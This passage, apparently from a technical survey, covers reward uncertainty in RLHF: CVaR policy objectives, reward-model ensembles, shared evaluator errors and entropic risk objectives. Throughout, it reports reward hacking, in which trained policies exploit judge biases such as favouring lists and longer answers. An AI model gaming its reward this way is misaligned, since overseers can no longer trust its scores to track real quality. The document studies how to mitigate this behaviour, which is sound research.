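Hahami and colleagues' adversary attacks each response separately. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) instead measure reward uncertainty for the policy as a whole. They infer a probability distribution over reward functions from human demonstrations or preferences, calculate the policy's expected return under each function, and maximize a weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR of these returns. The CVaR part of the gradient comes only from the reward functions under which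 the policy currently does worst.

This can favor a mixture of uncertain responses. Suppose response A is worth 2 under one reward function and 0 under another, response B is worth 0 and 2, and response C is worth 0.8 under both. With τ = 1, the pessimistic reward is 0.57 for A and for B, so C is the best single response. But a policy that mixes A and B equally has an expected reward of 1 under either function. Its average reward no longer depends on which function is correct. The reward still varies between responses, but this variation averages out over many uses.

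Javed and colleagues found that this kind of hedging beat other imitation-learning methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous. Whether it suits a language model depends on how bad individual failures are. If B were dangerous medical advice under one of the reward functions, giving it to half the users would be a poor way to protect the average.

### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

Two studies from 2023 showed what reward-model ensembles can and cannot do. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and trained ensembles of five smaller models on its preferences, with the same data but a different random seed for each model. The smaller models had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. In the noisy condition, 25% of the labels were wrong.

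In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the true score did not decline with either the worst-case rule or the variance penalty. With the plain average, it eventually declined when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with higher true scores than a single reward model, by about 30% without label noise and up to 75% with it. In PPO training, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

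Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with the largest models gave these win rates over the starting policy:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3% |
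| Average of five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining helped because models that shared a starting point tended to make the same mistakes. But even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. After reinforcement learning on an ensemble's average score, about half of the helpful-dialogue responses were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries had doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble overrated lists and longer summaries.

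The choice of rule made little difference in this study, and the plain average was usually among the best. The results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues partly because they used a large reward model as an artificial standard of quality. If that model shared a bias with the smaller ones, such as a preference for long answers, exploiting that bias would have counted as real improvement.

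Ensembles also need a common scale. Comparisons between responses determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so two reward models can rank every response identically and still appear to disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the scores for each pair centered near zero.

### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error, and the expected variance between their scores, are

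average error: σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)
disagreement: σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With five judges and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Correlation | Variance of average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A penalty on disagreement is therefore weakest when the average is least reliable. Adding judges does not solve this, because when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average error never falls below half that of a single judge's error.

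The scores also can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions. They also report a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that using an ensemble's disagreement to choose which responses to label worked no better than choosing at random. Disagreement may therefore be a poor way to predict where new labels would help.

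Judges from different companies may not be independent enough either. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent training experiments also show that averaging evaluators' judgments is not enough to keep reward in line with accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average judgment of four evaluators, one of which was the model itself. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. The experiment did not test a worst-case rule or a variance penalty.

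Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, using AI judges that scored answers against a list of criteria. Averaging two judges gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, worse than the 0.338 from the better judge alone. Excluding the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. Their best method also gave more weight to confident judges and reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge overall. GPT-4o-mini graded the test and was also one of the two training judges in the confidence-weighted method, so the 0.347 is more reliable evidence for filtering.

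Penalizing a disputed response makes it less likely, as if it were bad, while excluding it gives it no weight in the update. Exclusion makes more sense when the judges are as likely to underrate the response as to overrate it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gradual version that shrinks a response's weight in GRPO as its reward becomes more uncertain. In the paper's example, a wordy response with a mistaken score of 20 raises the group average to 9, so training discourages a good response that scored 8. The paper's uncertainty estimates identified accurate scores better than ensembles did on three datasets. However, the paper reports no reinforcement learning experiments, so its results don't support the abstract's claim that the method reduces reward hacking.

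*RewardUQ* did not test training either. It found that no method of estimating uncertainty was consistently best, and that the reward model's size and starting point mattered most. Methods that add a small scoring component to a fixed language model did much better when that model had already learned to score responses.

Caution can also be built into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give pessimistic scores, then trained policies on it with and without a KL penalty. The policy trained on the pessimistic model did better without the penalty, whereas removing the penalty with the original reward model led to reward hacking.

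### Seeking good outputs while distrusting high scores

Because the two risks are separate, a developer can be risk-seeking over outputs and cautious about rewards at once. One suitable objective uses a positive η₁ for outputs and a negative η₂ for doubt:

The following objective handles variable outputs and uncertain rewards as separate risks:
(1/η₁) log E over y of exp(η₁ r̃(x, y)) − τ KL(π ‖ π0),
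where r̃(x, y) = (1/η₂) log E over r of exp(η₂ r).
The parameter η₁ sets the attitude to risk from variation in the output y, and η₂ sets the attitude to risk from uncertainty about the reward r. Negative values are risk-averse and positive values are risk-seeking.

The second line lowers the reward of each uncertain response, and the first favors policies that sometimes produce responses with a high adjusted reward. With η₁ = 1 and η₂ = −1, and leaving out the KL penalty, P is worth 1.43 and Q is worth 0.57. For small values of both parameters, the objective before the penalty is approximately

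E[μ] + (η₁/2) Var[μ] + (η₂/2) E[σ²],

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the possible rewards for each response. Pooling all the reward models' scores into one entropic objective would force η₁ and η₂ to be equal, so seeking variety would also mean seeking doubt.

Coste and colleagues use an extreme version of this combination. They keep only the best of 12,500 outputs but score each by the worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score from any reward model. Their results show that the combination can work, at least when the models' errors differ. It doesn't protect against errors that the models share, and selection makes those errors worse. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the expected overstatement from picking the best of K responses by the judges' average score is at most √(2v log K), apart from a constant for the prompt, where v bounds the spread of the average error.

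The order of the two steps also matters. The objective above applies the cautious step to each response first, then the risk-seeking step across responses, so an equal mixture of A and B from the earlier example is worth only 0.57. If we instead apply the risk-seeking step under each reward function first, then the cautious step across reward functions, the mixture is worth 1.43. This second order suits a user who can recognize the better response, such as an expert choosing between two drafts. For that user, the best of two samples from the mixture is worth 1.5 on average, whichever reward function is correct. Choosing with the same uncertain reward models does not identify the better response, so the selected one is worth only 1 on average.
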